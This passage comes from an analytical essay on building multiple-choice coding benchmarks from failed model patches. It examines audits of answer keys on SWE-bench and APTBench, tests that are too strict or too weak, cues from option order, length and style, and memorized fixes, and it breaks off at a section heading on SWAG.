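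There is some evidence that working distractors make better questions. *Evaluating single-best-answer questions in dental materials education* reports a correlation of 0.53, across 691 questions, between the number of working distractors and how well a question separated strong students from weak ones. Experts often fail to write such distractors. *Rarely selected distractors in high stakes medical multiple-choice examinations* reports that 68.3% of the 2,948 distractors in a set of medical exams were each chosen by fewer than 5% of candidates, and that easier questions had more of these distractors. A builder who collects real failures at least starts with mistakes that some model submitted as solutions.

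### Where the analogy breaks down

The argument from education works when the mistakes used as wrong answers recur among the people who take the exam. For this reason, the *Statistical Standards* of NCES, the US government's education statistics agency, call for trial runs on people similar to the intended participants. In Patch MCQ, post-trained models write the distractors and base models answer the questions. A base model may not share the misunderstandings of a much more capable agent.

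*The effect of distracters on student performance on the force concept inventory* (Rebello and Zollman, 2004) found a mismatch of this kind in a well-known physics test. The test's designers had interviewed students from ninth grade to graduate school. But when Rebello and Zollman gave four of its questions, without the answer options, to students starting a university physics course, many of the wrong answers matched none of the test's distractors. They wrote new distractors from these answers and tried them on 234 students.

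One question asks what a box moving across a floor will do next. With the original options, 64% of students chose the correct answer, that the box immediately starts slowing to a stop. With a new option added, only 21% chose that answer, and 49% chose the new one, that the box slows down if the floor has friction and keeps its speed if it doesn't.

The new option is arguably right too, so its popularity may not mean that the original test had missed a common misconception. When Rebello and Zollman counted both answers as correct, the combined score was slightly above the original 64%. A distractor can be popular because it is a good answer, which is another reason to look at who chooses it.

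Distractors may not have to come from the examinees' own mistakes. On another question, one of the curved paths offered in the original test never appeared when students drew the object's path freely. Yet many students chose it when it was an option, and removing it and one other distractor raised the share of correct answers by about 20 percentage points. A base model might likewise choose an incorrect patch that it would never have written. The only way to find out whether a distractor works on the evaluated models is to see whether they choose it.

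Those choices are scarce because Yu and colleagues evaluate ten base models rather than hundreds of students. The 5% rule is useless with ten examinees, since a single choice is 10%. A builder could instead average the probabilities that the models give each distractor and find the ones to which every model gives a low probability. Ten models are still too few to judge reliably whether the better models favor a particular distractor.

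A builder could also copy the crowdsourcing procedure by grouping failed patches that make the same mistake and keeping the most common groups. This would remove rare errors and probably make the distractors more tempting. It would also make the exam harder for models that tend to make the same mistakes as the generators.

That can be fair, because a model that prefers a broken patch should lose marks, just as a student with a common misconception should. The comparison between A and B was unfair because the exam covered all of A's mistakes but only half of B's. Using generators that don't take the exam would avoid this bias, but the wrong answers would still have to contain mistakes that the evaluated models are inclined to make.

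## Audits of the answer key: is a failed patch wrong?

If a project's tests are too strict, correct patches can fail them and end up among the wrong answers in a multiple-choice exam. Tests that are too weak do less harm, because they only keep some subtly wrong patches out of the exam.

When a model writes its own patches, overly strict tests lower its score and weak tests raise it. In a benchmark that uses failed patches as wrong answers, overly strict tests are the bigger worry because they mark correct patches as wrong in the answer key.

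### The NVIDIA audit of APTBench

Yu and colleagues at NVIDIA audited 1,682 of APTBench's questions, including all the patch questions. They developed a rubric with help from an AI agent and applied it through automated review, which included running code and inspecting the repository where necessary. A question was invalid unless its designated answer was the only correct option.

| Question type | Questions | Invalid | Share invalid |
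|---|---|---|---|
| Fix Patch | 232 | 63 | 27.2% |
| Plan (choosing the next step) | 243 | 81 | 33.3% |
| Test Patch | 1,060 | 450 | 42.5% |
| Handle Error (responding to an error during installation) | 147 | 133 | 90.5% |
| All four types | 1,682 | 727 | 43.2% |

The Handle Error questions pull the total up. For the two patch types together, the share is 39.7%, or 513 questions out of 1,292.

The paper prints two examples, neither of which is a patch question. A Handle Error question asks how the SceneNN dataset was processed, but the answer marked correct is to reinstall a software package. A Plan question has two options with identical text, but only one is scored as correct.

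The NVIDIA team doesn't break the invalid questions down by cause, so the patch figures are hard to interpret. Some of the 63 invalid Fix Patch questions may have a correct patch among the distractors. In others, the developers' patch may be faulty, or the question may leave out code that a reader needs to tell the options apart.

If the first cause explains every invalid Fix Patch question, so that each has at least one correct patch among its three distractors, then between 9% and 27% of all Fix Patch distractors are correct patches. The low figure applies if each invalid question has exactly one correct distractor, and the high figure if all three are correct. Both figures would be lower if some questions were invalid for other reasons.

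Test Patch often asks several questions about the same issue, so one poor official test can invalidate more than one question. At an average of 3.5 questions per issue, fewer than 130 issues with poor tests could account for all 450 invalid questions.

The audit as a whole also warrants caution, because the NVIDIA team used the results to justify a competing benchmark it was proposing. The reviewing was automated, and the team reports no human check of the verdicts. Still, even if half of the verdicts on patch questions were mistaken, about a fifth of those questions would be invalid.

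### Tests that reject correct patches

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) provides better evidence on strict tests. It reports that many unfair tests remained in the benchmark, even though three experts had screened each of the 1,699 candidate problems when OpenAI created it in 2024.

The new audit covered 138 of the 500 problems, which OpenAI's model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked the ones they flagged. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems, or 82 of them:

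- 35.5% had narrow tests, which insist on details of the developers' own solution.
- 18.8% had wide tests, which check for features that the description never mentions.
- 5.1% had other faults.

One narrow test comes from Pylint, a program that checks Python code. A user wanted Pylint's tool for drawing class diagrams to read type hints, which state what kind of value a variable holds. The developers' fix added a function, `get_annotation`, and their tests import it by name. A patch that reads type hints correctly but gives its function a different name fails as soon as the tests load. SWE-bench's filtering was meant to remove tasks like this, but this one got through.

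One example of a wide test comes from SymPy, a mathematics library. The developers fixed three faults in one function with a single pull request, but the task describes only one of them. OpenAI's models often fixed the described fault but failed the tests for the other two.

In a multiple-choice exam, all of these rejected patches could be used as wrong answers. The SymPy question would be especially unfair because the model would have to choose between a patch that fixes exactly what the user reported and one that also changes the function in ways nobody asked for. Choosing the smaller patch would be reasonable, but it would be marked wrong.

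The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to SWE-bench Verified as a whole, because OpenAI chose problems that were hard for o3. If the other 362 problems are all sound, 16% of the benchmark is faulty. But the hard problems matter most here, because distractors come from problems that models fail.

APTBench may be worse off than this, because it takes its patch questions from SWE-bench Lite, which the 2024 review did not filter.

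### The later audit of SWE-bench Pro

In February, OpenAI advised other developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro. It withdrew that advice after a second audit, described in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then had the flagged tasks reviewed in two ways. AI agents examined each task's code, tests and failed attempts, and a researcher made the final judgment. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each task. The agents and the researcher judged 200 tasks to be broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while the engineers judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

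The faults include overly strict tests, prompts that leave out something the tests require, misleading prompts, and tests that miss incomplete fixes. OpenAI points out that developers write a pull request's tests to check one particular change. They have no reason to allow for every other valid solution.

In the comparison between agents and engineers, the human reviewers were harsher than the automated ones. This eases the concern that the NVIDIA audit's automated reviewer found too many faults, but only modestly, since the NVIDIA team used a different rubric on different questions.

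### Why better generators make the problem worse

Unfair tests do little harm when the generators are weak, because there are few correct patches to reject. As generators improve, they make fewer real mistakes, and correct patches make up a larger share of what the tests reject.

Suppose that a generator writes a correct patch with probability c, that a share u of the tasks have unfair tests, and that those tests reject a share r of the correct patches they see. If the tests catch every wrong patch, the share of failed patches that are actually correct is

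m = u · r · c / (1 − c + u · r · c)

The top line is the chance that the generator writes a correct patch and the tests reject it. The bottom line adds the chance, 1 − c, that the patch is wrong. With u at 16%, the lowest estimate for SWE-bench Verified, the formula gives these results:

| Chance that the generator's patch is correct | Correct patches among failures, if unfair tests reject all correct patches | If they reject half |
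|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| 30% | 6% | 3% |
| 50% | 14% | 7% |
| 80% | 39% | 24% |
| 95% | 75% | 60% |

The top row is close to the first SWE-bench experiments, in which the best model resolved about 2% of the issues. Nearly every failed patch from that period was wrong. The bottom rows are closer to the best models of 2026, whose failed patches are much less reliable as examples of wrong answers.

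This illustration assumes that the generator is as likely to be right on unfair tasks as on fair ones, but the general point doesn't depend on the exact numbers. A builder who switches to stronger generators to get subtler distractors will also get more correct patches mislabeled as wrong, unless someone repairs the tests first.

Patch MCQ drops every task that no agent solves, which gives it some protection against tests that reject every reasonable patch. But an agent can still pass an unfair test if it has memorized the official solution. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, requires a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 recalled in its reasoning that `edit_only` was introduced around Django 4.1.

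If a successful run like that became a question, the remembered solution would be the correct answer. The distractors would be other models' patches that did everything the description asked but lacked `edit_only`. Patch MCQ's rule that every distractor must fail the tests can't prevent this, because the tests themselves are wrong.

### Wrong patches that pass

Three studies have measured the opposite fault, weak tests. Their headline figures look similar but count different things.

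In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to write additional tests. They ran them on the developers' fix and on model-written patches that had already passed. Whenever the results differed, two of the researchers examined the tests and patches by hand.

In one example from Seaborn, a charting library, a function that fits a curve to data had to handle missing values in x or y. The official test only used data with missing values in both. A patch by an IBM agent passed that test but raised an error when only x had missing values.

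The new tests exposed gaps like this in 23 of the 300 SWE-bench Lite tasks and 26 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. On those 23 Lite tasks, 170 of the 599 patches that had passed (28.4%) were wrong. On the 26 Verified tasks, 92 of the 584 that had passed (15.7%) were wrong. These rates cover only tasks already known to have weak tests, so they are not error rates for the benchmarks as a whole.

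Yu, Zhu and colleagues also found mistakes in the script that reads the test results, so a verdict can be wrong even when the tests are good. The script was written for logs that put each test's name and result on one line. When an entry ran over two lines, it could record a comment as the test's name. Repairing the script changed the lists of required tests for more than half of the tasks in both benchmarks. It also exposed 64 wrong patches in Lite and 79 in Verified that had counted as passes.

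Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined 877 patches that three coding tools wrote and that passed on SWE-bench Verified. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, so it can miss a patch that breaks something tested in another file. Wang and colleagues first ran all of the developers' test files, and 7.8% of the patches failed.

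PatchDiff is a tool that looks for differences in behavior between two patches. It finds functions that the patches affect, uses a language model to write tests that pass with one patch and fail with the other, and runs those tests. It found such a test for 29.6% of the patches, so these patches behave differently from the developers' fix in at least one situation.

A patch that behaves differently isn't necessarily wrong. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of these patches by hand and judged 22 to be wrong and 4 to be correct. They couldn't decide about the other 51 because the issues didn't specify the behavior in question.

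One of the undecided patches concerns Matplotlib, another charting library. A user reported an error when saving a figure in a format that Python can load again later. Both the model's patch and the developers' patch remove the error. Once the figure is loaded, the developers' version still gives access to its canvas, the object it is drawn on, while the model's version leaves the canvas empty. The issue doesn't specify which should happen.

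Wang and colleagues estimate that about 11% of the passing patches are wrong, counting only the clear cases and the patches that failed the developers' other tests. If all the undecided patches were wrong too, the figure would be about 31%. Much of that range comes from vague issues, which more testing would not clarify.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), the largest of the three studies, has the same lead author as *UTBoost*. It strengthens the tests in two stages. First, a language model writes tests for lines of code that the official fix affects and the existing tests never run. Then a model writes deliberately faulty versions of the official fix, and if one still passes the tests, the model writes a new test to catch it.

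The stronger tests rejected 19.78% of the passing patches by 30 leading agents (2,184 of 11,041). The top agent on SWE-bench Verified dropped to fifth place, with its score falling from 78.8% to 62.2%.

| Study | Patches examined | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu, Zhu and colleagues | Passing patches on 23 Lite tasks with weak tests | Patches that the added tests showed to be wrong | 28.4% |
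| Wang and colleagues | 877 passing patches on Verified | Patches that behave differently from the official fix | 29.6% |
| Wang and colleagues | The same 877 patches | Estimate of patches that are wrong | 11% |
| Yu, Cao and colleagues | 11,041 passing patches on Verified | Patches that the stronger tests reject | 19.78% |

By these figures, between a tenth and a fifth of passing patches are probably wrong, and APTBench can't use them as distractors.

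Weak tests may also have let faulty patches through as correct answers in Patch MCQ. If rates of 11% to 20% applied, about 60 to 115 of the 576 questions from SWE-bench Verified would have a faulty patch marked as correct. The true number could well be lower, because the models that wrote Patch MCQ's answers are stronger than the ones in these studies. A faulty answer may still be the best option, because it passes tests that the distractors fail.

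### Stronger tests can be too strict

A benchmark builder might adopt the stronger tests, which would turn some subtly wrong patches into distractors. But tests derived from the official fix may require details that only that fix has.

Yu, Cao and colleagues checked their own tests for all 500 tasks by hand. In 53 tasks, they found tests tied too closely to the official fix and corrected them. If they leave out those 53 tasks, the share of rejected patches is about 15%.

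Their main example shows that it can be hard to decide whether a failed patch is wrong. The issue is a request to change how Django passes a password to a database program. The new method accepts only text, so the official fix converts the password to text first. The original tests don't include a password stored as a number, so 25 patches passed without the conversion. Those patches fail the stronger tests. Converting the password is clearly safer, but it is debatable whether the issue requires it.

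Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, provide the most direct evidence on whether a failed patch is wrong. They asked Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 to review 90 patches that coding agents had written for Django. All 90 had passed the original tests, but 60 failed the SWE-ABS tests and 30 passed. Each model reviewed every patch at three effort settings, which control how much work the model does before answering.

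After the reviews, Shen and colleagues rechecked all 90 labels against seven written rules. AI agents applied the rules, each of the three authors checked 30 patches, and the first author made the final decisions. They changed 11 labels:

- Eight wrong patches became correct. In seven cases, the failing test checked a detail that the issue doesn't specify, such as the name of a helper function or the wording of a message. In the eighth, the test itself was broken.
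- Three correct patches became wrong, because the researchers found an input that the official fix handles and the patch doesn't.

This left 55 wrong patches and 35 correct ones. Claude Opus 5.5 then judged whether the issue required the behavior that each wrong patch had failed on. It answered yes for 6 patches, no for 32 and unclear for 14. The other three had no failing test to judge. Of the 60 patches the SWE-ABS tests rejected, only 6 clearly failed to do something the issue asked for.

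The reviewers' mistakes followed a similar pattern. These are the totals for all three models and all three effort settings:

| Does the issue require the tested behavior? | Wrong patches | Reviews that accepted a wrong patch |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 6 | 17 of 54 (31%) |
| Unclear | 14 | 70 of 126 (56%) |
| No | 32 | 188 of 288 (65%) |

The models accepted wrong patches about twice as often when the issue didn't require the tested behavior. Haiku at low effort was an exception and accepted five of the six patches in the top row. Six patches is a very small sample, and the judgments came from a single model that was also one of the reviewers.

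The written reviews suggest that the models often noticed the defect and decided it didn't matter. Of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, 111 described the defect that made it wrong. Shen and colleagues didn't determine why the models accepted these patches anyway. One likely reason is that the models judged the patches against the issue, as instructed, while the labels came from tests based on the official fix.

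The study also casts some doubt on the official fixes. The models rejected a correct patch 27 times, and in 18 of these cases they pointed to a real defect that the official fix shares. Language models made these classifications, and no person checked them. If the classifications are right, a careful model could have a good reason to reject an answer that the benchmark counts as correct.

All of Shen and colleagues' patches had passed the original tests, so none of them could have become a distractor under those tests. The figure of 32 out of 55 therefore doesn't tell us what share of distractors in an exam like APTBench are unfair. Ordinary failed patches usually fail more completely. In the first SWE-bench experiments, 94% of Claude 2's failed patches didn't make a single fail-to-pass test pass. We would expect this result from a patch that doesn't fix the bug, but a correct patch that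 fails because of a missing function name, as in the Pylint example, produces the same result.

The result does apply to a builder who replaces the original tests with stronger ones. The additional distractors would be subtle, but many would also be open to dispute, so someone would have to check each one against the issue before using it.

### Why test patches are harder to label

In the NVIDIA team's audit, Test Patch questions were invalid much more often than Fix Patch questions. The team doesn't explain the difference, but a good test can end up as a wrong answer in several ways.

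A test can have the right idea and still break the matching rule (fail before the fix, pass after it) for reasons that don't show in its text. Take three invented tests for the Astropy bug, each of which compares the function's output with the correct table:

- The first test imports the function from a file where it no longer lives. It crashes on both versions of the code.
- The second test opens a sample file using a path that works only from the project's main folder. The test program starts in another folder, so this test crashes too.
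- The third test needs a package that the testing machine doesn't have.

All three fail after the fix, so a builder who follows the rule would count them as wrong answers. A model given only the issue and the options cannot determine where a file is or which packages are installed. It can determine that the test checks the right thing and may choose the test for that reason.

Such failures are common. Wang and colleagues compared PatchDiff with two existing test-writing programs, trying each on 133 patches. Pynguin produced tests for only 3 because of repeated errors. CoverUp produced tests for only 40, partly because it had trouble setting up what the tests needed, such as a database for Django. OpenAI says it created SWE-bench Verified partly because of a similar problem in the original benchmark, where some tests could fail depending on the operating system or Python version.

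Tests can also give different results from one run to the next, for example because they depend on timing. PatchDiff runs each test 20 times with each patch and keeps the test only if one of the patches passes every time. A benchmark builder who runs each test only once could label a patch right or wrong by chance.

Judging tests against the official fix creates another difficulty. In the Matplotlib example, a model might write a test that saves a figure, loads it and checks that the canvas is empty. The test exposes the bug because it fails on the old code, where saving the figure raises an error. But it also fails on the fixed code because the developers chose to keep the canvas available. The test therefore becomes a distractor, even though the issue gives no reason to prefer the developers' choice.

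The correct answer can also look wrong. Pylint's official test imports `get_annotation`, a function that doesn't exist in the old code and that the issue never mentions. If this test appeared in a question, a model with detailed knowledge of the repository might reject it as a mistake. A narrow test puts correct patches among the wrong answers in Fix Patch questions, while in Test Patch questions it is the answer marked correct.

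A benchmark builder could avoid many of these problems by recording how each test failed. A test that passes on the old code does not detect the bug, and a careful reader can often work that out from the issue and the test. A test that crashes on both versions may do so only because it has the wrong path, so it makes a poor distractor unless the question shows how the repository is set up.

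## Experiments on cues that give the answer away

A model can sometimes pick the right patch without judging the code. The right patch might usually be the longest, look human-written, or have appeared in the model's training data. Such cues could raise scores even if every patch were labeled correctly.

### The order of the options

Language models tend to favor some answer letters over others, whatever the options are. Yu and colleagues at NVIDIA correct for this in Patch MCQ by asking each question four times with cyclic rotation, which keeps the options in the same sequence but starts at a different point each time. Every option therefore appears once under each letter.

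Each time, they read the probability that the model gives to each letter and scale the four numbers so that they add up to 1. They then average the results for each option:

P(o) = ¼ · Σ (r = 0 to 3) p_r(ℓ_r(o))

Here o is an option, r is one of the four orders, ℓ_r(o) is the option's letter in that order, and p_r is the scaled probability of that letter. The option with the highest average counts as the model's answer.

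Suppose a model gives 45% to the letter A and 15% to each of B, C and D, then adds 10 points to whichever letter holds the right option. If the right option is C, A gets 45% and C only 25%, so the model wrongly answers A. Asked once per question, it is right only when the answer is A, which is a quarter of the time. If the options are rotated through all four letters and the probabilities averaged, each wrong option gets 22.5% and the right one 32.5%, so the model gets every question right.

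The cancellation works only over a full cycle. If one of the four readings fails, Yu and colleagues leave the whole question unscored.

They measured the effect on ten base models with the DeepSWE questions:

| Base model | One order | Four orders | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.6% | 50.3% | +4.7 |
| Hy3-Preview | 42.7% | 50.8% | +8.1 |
| Nemotron-Nano | 29.1% | 28.7% | −0.5 |
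| Mean of all ten | 37.2% | 41.1% | +3.9 |

Hy3-Preview gained the most points, and only Nemotron-Nano lost any. Rotation also moved Hy3-Preview from second place to first, although its half-point lead is about four questions out of 756.

Some of the gain may come from repeated attempts rather than from changing the letters. In this experiment, the models wrote up to 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer, so the four-order score averages four separate attempts at the problem. Asking the same question four times with the answers in the same order would show how much the extra attempts contribute.

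Qin and colleagues don't describe any rotation for APTBench. They give the model one prompt per question, and they don't report how often the right patch appears under each letter. A weak model that always answers A would score the share of right patches listed under A, which could easily be a few points above or below 25% with 232 questions.

A much stricter approach is to require the right answer in every order of the options. *CodeReviewQA* (Lin, Liu et al., 2025) tested 72 models on 900 real code reviews, in which one developer comments on another's code. In one task, the model sees the comment and four possible edits, and must pick the edit the reviewer asked for. It gets credit only if it is right in all 24 orders. The invented model above would score zero under this rule, compared with 25% from a single order and 100% with rotation.

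Small models do badly on this test. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct got 12.2% on the version with easier distractors, while Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct got 97.1%. Yet when the small model wrote the edit itself, it matched the developers' version exactly for 30.3% of the reviews. Lin and colleagues suspect memorization when a model can write an edit but fails the multiple-choice questions about it. A strong preference for one answer letter would produce the same pattern.

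### The length of the options

Students can sometimes gain marks by picking the longest option, because exam writers tend to add detail to the correct answer. Length could also give away the correct patch. In the SymPy example, the developers fixed three faults while the issue described one, so their patch would probably be longer than a model's. The Astropy fix changes one word, so it might well be the shortest option.

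Yu and colleagues remove the simplest version of this cue from their DeepSWE set. They choose its 756 questions so that the right action is the longest option in 189, the second longest in another 189, and so on. A model that always picks the longest option, or always the shortest, therefore scores 25%. The right action also appears 189 times under each letter, so always answering A scores 25% too. They also rebalance the SWE-bench Verified set for length, but don't give counts.

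Length can still be a clue to the answer even if the right action is equally often the longest, second longest, third longest and shortest of the four options. For example, if right actions never exceed 20 lines but wrong ones sometimes run to 50, a model could beat chance by ruling out options longer than 20 lines.

Qin and colleagues controlled for length in another part of APTBench, where the model has to pick the best of several research reports. They told the language model that wrote the flawed reports to match the length of the original, so that the original couldn't be identified by length alone. They describe no such control for patches. Padding or trimming a failed patch would defeat the purpose of using real failures, so a builder who wants to balance patch lengths has to do it by choosing which questions to include, as Yu and colleagues did.

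### The author's style

In both benchmarks, the right and wrong options have different authors, which could create a shortcut. This is an inference from how the two teams made the questions, and neither team tested for it directly.

On APTBench, a model might pick the patch that looks human-written. The prompt may encourage this, since each of its three solved examples presents a developer's patch as right and models' patches as wrong. On Patch MCQ, a model might pick the action that most resembles the rest of the record, since the same agent wrote both the record and the right action. If the agent made all its earlier edits with short Python scripts, an option that does the same may stand out.

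The shortcut in Patch MCQ may be weaker than it seems, because the models that wrote the wrong actions had read the same record and may have copied some of its patterns.

### Scoring each option alone

Yu and colleagues ran an experiment that bears on this shortcut, although its purpose was to compare scoring methods. They gave a base model the agent's record followed by a single option, and measured how well the model could predict the option's text. They repeated this for each option and took the most predictable one as the model's answer. The measure is bits per byte:

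BPB = −(1 / |B|) · Σ_j log₂ p(t_j | everything before t_j)

The t_j are the option's tokens, p is the probability the model gives to each one, and |B| is the option's length in bytes (roughly one per character of code). Dividing by length keeps long options from scoring worse just because they contain more text. A low value means the model gave the text a high probability for its length.

If the right action stood out as the natural continuation of the record, this method should find it often. These are the average scores of the ten base models:

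| Scoring method | DeepSWE | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Each option alone | 26.9% | 36.7% |
| All options together, no reasoning | 38.6% | 49.7% |
| All options together, with reasoning | 41.1% | 50.4% |

On DeepSWE, scoring each option on its own is barely better than guessing. The ten models score between 26.2% and 28.3%, and random guessing would usually score within about three points of 25%. The same models do much better when they see the options together. These results are good evidence against a strong form of the style shortcut, in which the right action is the one that reads most like what came before.

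The results on SWE-bench Verified are less reassuring. Every model scores between 32.5% and 40.5% without comparing any options, so something makes the right actions easier to predict. Style probably doesn't explain the difference between the two sets, because the same three agents supplied the right actions for both. The SWE-bench Verified bugs may be easier, or the models may have seen the fixes during training. Seeing the options together doesn't help Nemotron-Nano, the weakest of the ten models, which scores 34.7% on the options alone and 34.2% on the full question.

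Even on DeepSWE, the experiment can't exclude a weaker style effect, because bits per byte depends on the content of the text as well as its style. A wrong action may be very ordinary code, while the right one contains an unusual line that is hard to predict. The right action could then match the agent's style and still be no more predictable than the others.

The other reason is that some differences in style may be noticeable only when the options are side by side. A model that sees all four might detect that one resembles the record more than the others do. Some of the gain from showing the options together could come from this, and the experiment can't separate that part from any gain due to better judgment of the code.

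A builder could test the shortcut directly by adding failed actions from the agent that wrote the record. If GPT-5.6 Sol wrote both the right action and one of the wrong ones, its style would no longer identify the answer. For APTBench, a builder could have one model rewrite all four patches in the same style. After rerunning the tests to check that each patch still passes or fails as before, the builder could see whether scores fall.

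### Does the look of code sway models?

Research on language models as judges of code makes a style effect plausible. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) tested judges on programs that did the same thing but differed in features such as variable names, claims of correctness and appeals to authority. In one example, a judge correctly rejected a faulty program, then accepted it after the researchers added an appeal to authority.

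*Bias in the Loop* (2026), an audit of model judges for software engineering, tests whether judges prefer code from their own model family. It suggests that a similar style could cause such a preference. However, the test labels one of the candidates as the work of the judge's family, so it can reveal a preference for the label but can't show that a judge recognises related code without one.

Models may rely more on appearance when they struggle with the logic. Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, had eight models judge 2,686 Java and Python functions, some written by people and some by the same eight models, and compared the verdicts with test results. GPT-4-turbo, the best judge, still accepted half of the incorrect functions.

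These studies are indirect evidence for patch questions, because the judges had post-training and assessed short programs rather than edits to a large repository. GPT-4-turbo is also an old model.

### Remembered fixes

The developers' fixes for SWE-bench issues are public on GitHub, where companies collect code to train models. A model that has memorized a fix can pick it out of four options without working out why the others fail. This is a greater risk for APTBench than for Patch MCQ, because APTBench's right answers are the public patches. An agent wrote new patches for the right answers in Patch MCQ, but for a fix as small as Astropy's, the agent's patch may be identical to the developers'.

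Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, used two tasks to look for signs of memorization. In the first, they gave ten OpenAI and Anthropic models the text of an issue and the name of the project, but no code or list of files, and asked which file needed editing. In the second, the researchers deleted the functions that the developers had changed and asked a model to write them again from the issue and the rest of the file. They measured how many of the model's five-token sequences also appeared in the developers' version.

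They compared SWE-bench Verified with issues that models were less likely to have memorized:

| Source of the issues | Models that named the right file (range) | Highest overlap with the developers' function |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 60–76% | 35.0% |
| The rest of SWE-bench | 57–71% | 28.9% |
| Newer issues from the same projects | 50–68% | 18.3% |
| Two other popular projects, pandas and PyTorch | 53% at most | 17.7% |

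Both measures fall as the issues get further from the famous benchmark. The pattern remained when Liang and colleagues removed the issues that mention the file by name, including 27% of those in SWE-bench Verified.

The file-naming results are weaker evidence of memorized fixes than they look. A programmer who knows scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, could guess that a ridge regression bug is in `sklearn/linear_model/ridge.py` without having seen the fix. Also, the comparison with pandas and PyTorch uses the earliest issues available from those projects, and their files may have moved since. Human annotators chose the SWE-bench Verified issues partly for their clear descriptions, which should make the right file easier to guess.

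The overlap results are harder to explain in other ways, especially the drop from 35.0% to 18.3% within the same projects. But easier problems would also produce more overlap, because a correct function naturally shares text with the developers' version. Liang and colleagues themselves call this kind of measure noisy for complex patches.

*Cross-Context Verification* (2026) proposes another way to detect memory: giving a model the same problem in several separate sessions. A model that remembers the solution should produce the same answer each time, while one that works it out should produce varying answers. This seems more useful for long patches than for short ones. For example, nearly every competent attempt at the Astropy bug would replace `1` with `right`, whether or not the model had seen the fix.

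*SWE Atlas* (2026), a newer benchmark for coding agents, reports that when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it screened three SWE-bench sets for signs of memorization and left the flagged problems out of its headline results.

*SWE Atlas* compared agents' successful patches on new tasks with the reference solutions, using two measures of similarity. On test-writing tasks, Opus 4.7 scored 0.10 and 0.16, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.08 and 0.14. These scores are far too low for the agents to have been copying from memory, although *SWE Atlas* notes that they don't prove the absence of contamination.

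A check like this is too weak for multiple choice. The model only has to find the fix more familiar than three alternatives, and it may recognise a patch that it couldn't write from memory.

This also limits a more hopeful result from Lin and colleagues, who argue that turning code reviews into multiple-choice questions reduces the effect of memorization. They measured how often two base models could continue a text with exactly the right five tokens. The rate fell from 40.3% on the original reviews to 25.1% on the multiple-choice versions for Llama-3.1-70B, and from 42.0% to 26.8% for Qwen2.5-72B.

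But the multiple-choice text includes newly made wrong answers, which neither model could have seen. These alone would lower the average, even if the models remembered the right answers perfectly. A familiar answer might be easier to spot among three unfamiliar ones. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that models may still benefit from having learned the content of the reviews.

### Hiding the question

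A choices-only test checks whether the options reveal the answer. The model gets the four options without the question. If it scores well above 25%, the options must contain some clue.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right answers in several general benchmarks from the options alone. They then tested it on questions that weren't in its training data. It got 39% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, where guessing earns 25%. On TruthfulQA v2, which has two options per question, it got 83%.

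Wrong answers written by models seem to make the problem worse. MMLU-Pro extends MMLU from four options to ten, using extra wrong answers written by GPT-4 Turbo. Random guessing would score 10% on it, but the trained model scored 41%. The trained model also scored 61% on an imitation of MMLU in which a language model wrote the questions and all the options.

The MMLU-Pro result is more relevant to APTBench because both benchmarks mix right answers from people with wrong answers from models. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-4 Turbo made up its wrong answers on purpose, and such answers may be easier to spot than failed attempts.

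A high choices-only score doesn't prove that models use the shortcut in the real exam. Chandak and colleagues point out that a model may ignore such clues when it can also see the question. Without special training, Qwen3-4B scored just 23% on MMLU-Pro when shown only the options.

A model can answer a multiple-choice question correctly without seeing the question and without using a shortcut, so it matters how it gets the answer. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice benchmarks, uses three strong language models to look for questions that can be answered from the options alone. Models do much better on questions that they can also answer this way, but they do slightly worse on the questions that the toolkit flags as having shortcuts than on the rest.

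That distinction would be especially important for patches, because a patch shows the old line, the new line and some of the code around them. Without reading the issue, a good programmer might work out from four patches for the Astropy bug what the function should do and which edit achieves it. A score of 40% could then reflect real skill with code.

Neither Qin and colleagues nor Yu and colleagues report a choices-only test, and no one appears to have published results from one on questions built from failed patches. This gap is surprising because the test needs no new patches and no further runs of the test suite.

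A builder could run Patch MCQ in several versions. One would hide both the issue and the agent's record. Another would replace the record with one from a different task by the same agent. If a model scored higher with the replacement than with no record, it would probably be recognising the author, since the replacement contains nothing about the bug.

Anyone who trains a model on APTBench's options would have to put all the questions about an issue in the same half of the data. Test Patch questions about the same issue probably share a correct test, so the model could otherwise memorize that test from the training half and recognize it in the test half.

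A choices-only test would also miss any clue in the issue itself. *Cross-Context Verification* cites a manual check by Aleithan and colleagues (2024), who found that for 32.67% of the successful patches they examined, the issue or its comments already contained a solution. When a user suggests the exact line to change, a model can match that line to one of the options without judging whether it works. A benchmark builder could measure this effect by deleting the suggested fixes from the issues and comparing the scores before and after.

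## Experiments on whether one model's errors mislead other models

A model is at a disadvantage when it has to choose between a correct patch and its own failed one. It is less clear whether the same failed patch would mislead other models, or whether it would mislead closely related models more than unrelated ones. Nobody appears to have tested this with patches. Most of the evidence comes from tests of common sense and general knowledge, for which researchers have used models to select the wrong answer options since 2018.

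### From SWAG to HellaSwag

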